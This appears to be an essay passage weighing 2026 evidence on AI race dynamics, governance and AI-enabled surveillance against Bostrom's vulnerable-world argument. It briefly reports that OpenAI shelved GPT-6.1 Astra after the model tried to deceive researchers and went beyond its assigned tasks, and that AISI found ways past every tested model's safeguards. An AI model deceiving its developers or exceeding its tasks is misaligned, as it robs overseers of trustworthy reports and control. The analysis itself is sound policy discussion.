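The most detailed evidence about speed comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

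METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, but considers the figure very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models in the analysis. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, in which case Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times what it used to be. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

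If progress has doubled in speed, a company that spends three extra months on safety tests now gives up progress that would once have taken six months. This strengthens the incentive in Bostrom's note 29, provided that rivals don't stop too. Faster progress would also draw balls from the urn more quickly, but METR measured performance on tasks with clear answers, and those results may not apply to new inventions.

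Anthropic required METR to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive could be commercial, cautious or both. If the race model is right, such secrecy might make a race safer, but it also prevents outsiders from checking METR's conclusion.

A company's own account of its progress can also be hard to interpret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company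 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

There is also good evidence of restraint. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety results. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI had expected to launch it in October as a major improvement on a model only weeks old.

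Here a leading developer gave up a product for safety during intense competition, which counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which nobody ever stops. But it gave up fairly little. The public could use a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, after a delay of about two months. A model that deceives its own developers is also a poor product, as Brundage's point about customers who prefer safer systems would suggest. A harder test would be giving up a model that sold well, seemed safe enough and carried a small chance of catastrophe, when a rival was about to overtake. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that situation has arisen.

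The episode also has some bearing on Type-0 dangers, which are those that careful tests miss, although in this case the tests caught the problem before release.

Some leaders of these companies now say openly that they want to limit the pace of AI development. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. Two months later, when METR published its estimate, Scripps News ran the headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

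On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more specific proposal. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Such an agreement would directly address the problem in note 29, but it would depend on a measure of ability that rivals trusted and could not easily cheat. The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text, which is easy to calculate but only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. The proposal is not yet binding on any developer.

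A company that asks everyone to slow down while it speeds up might be insincere, or it might be caught in a collective action problem, in which stopping alone would only put someone less careful in the lead. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the record so far which is right. An enforceable offer to stop if others did would be much better evidence of sincerity.

### What states have agreed

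If companies cannot commit to limits on their own, states might impose them. States' record on this is a test of global governance, which matters most for Type-2a vulnerabilities. To end a race, a rule would have to prohibit certain actions by developers, require states to enforce the prohibition, and let each state check that the others comply.

The first international summit on AI safety took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognized that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but imposed no obligations. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

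The legal scholar Simon Chesterman describes what followed the Bletchley summit as whiplash. Several countries founded AI safety institutes. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that two years later Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit in Paris had replaced "AI Safety" in its name with "AI Action". Many who attended the Paris summit found it more like a trade show, and Britain and the United States both declined to sign its final statement.

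More broadly, Chesterman judges that international responses remain fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. He found little willingness at a UN summit that year to create an ambitious institution, and even less to fund one. He also notes that a few private companies make the most important decisions, such as what to build and when to release it. A treaty between states would therefore work only if each state could control its own developers.

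The leaders of the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, discussed the technology in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

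On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These checks could be a first step towards verification, depending on who carried them out and whether a country could refuse them. No other government has committed to the compact so far.

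The incident channel is probably the most immediately useful of these steps, because it could stop two governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. None of the other steps yet requires a developer to wait or lets a rival confirm that the developer has waited. Location checks on AI chips might eventually help rivals confirm this, but governments would first have to agree on something to verify.

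This record is consistent with Bostrom's view that states cooperate too slowly. Chesterman similarly argues from history that major international institutions have needed a crisis to bring them about, such as the world wars that preceded the League of Nations and the United Nations. He accepts the Montreal Protocol as an exception. He also argues that AI is moving fast without any consensus on the problem, though he adds in a footnote that worries about computer security after the release of Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be changing attitudes by mid-2026.

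Three years is a short time in diplomacy, though, and chemists waited thirteen years for the Montreal Protocol. States have also been arguing about a danger that many governments still doubt, so their slowness shows little about how they would behave if everyone accepted that a particular technology was a black ball. And the lack of one central agreement does not prove a lack of governance. In *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, the book Chesterman's essay reviews, Matthijs Maas sees some advantage in overlapping institutions that can experiment and learn from one another. That might work well for ordinary harms from AI, but in a race it would leave open what happens to the one state that stays out.

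### Is preventive policing getting easier?

AI companies now do a narrow kind of preventive policing. They monitor what people ask their models to do, block some requests and ban some users. This could stop part of a Type-1 attack at the planning stage without monitoring or restricting people who don't use their models.

AI safeguards are getting stronger but are still far from reliable. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of the better-protected one. It also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 per cent of the people who used AI gave no sign of having trouble with its safeguards. Developers also cannot monitor an open-weight model that someone runs in private.

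AI has also made it much cheaper to watch everyone. The High-tech Panopticon depends on software that can follow what people say and do, which only partly existed in 2019. If a person speaks 16,000 words a day, a year of their speech comes to about eight million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At AISI's price for DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 per 100 million tokens, a model could read a transcript of it all for about nine cents. Fresh speech would probably cost more, because AISI's price comes from tests in which a model rereads much of the same text. Even at ten times the price, a year's speech would cost less than a dollar, compared with Bostrom's total budget of $140.

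Besides reading text, the system would need to analyse video, and somebody would have to pay for the devices, storage and officers. Cheap software doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. Nobody knows whether current AI could catch plotters while wrongly flagging no more than one innocent person in 10,000, and testing this would be hard because there are too few real plotters.

Governments already use simpler systems. London's Metropolitan Police scans faces in the street and compares them with a list of wanted people. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have gone much further. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that their system combined information from many sources and flagged people for investigation, sometimes for lawful behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity. This is the closest existing system to the preventive policing Bostrom describes, and the Chinese authorities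 used it as part of a campaign of mass detention against a Muslim minority. That is strong evidence for the critics' fear that a state will use such a system against people it distrusts, but it is no evidence that the system can find someone secretly planning mass destruction.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, officers normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority. The Act also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them. Together these rules would make most of the High-tech Panopticon illegal for ordinary policing. But the Act does not apply to national security, the reason a government would most likely give for building one.
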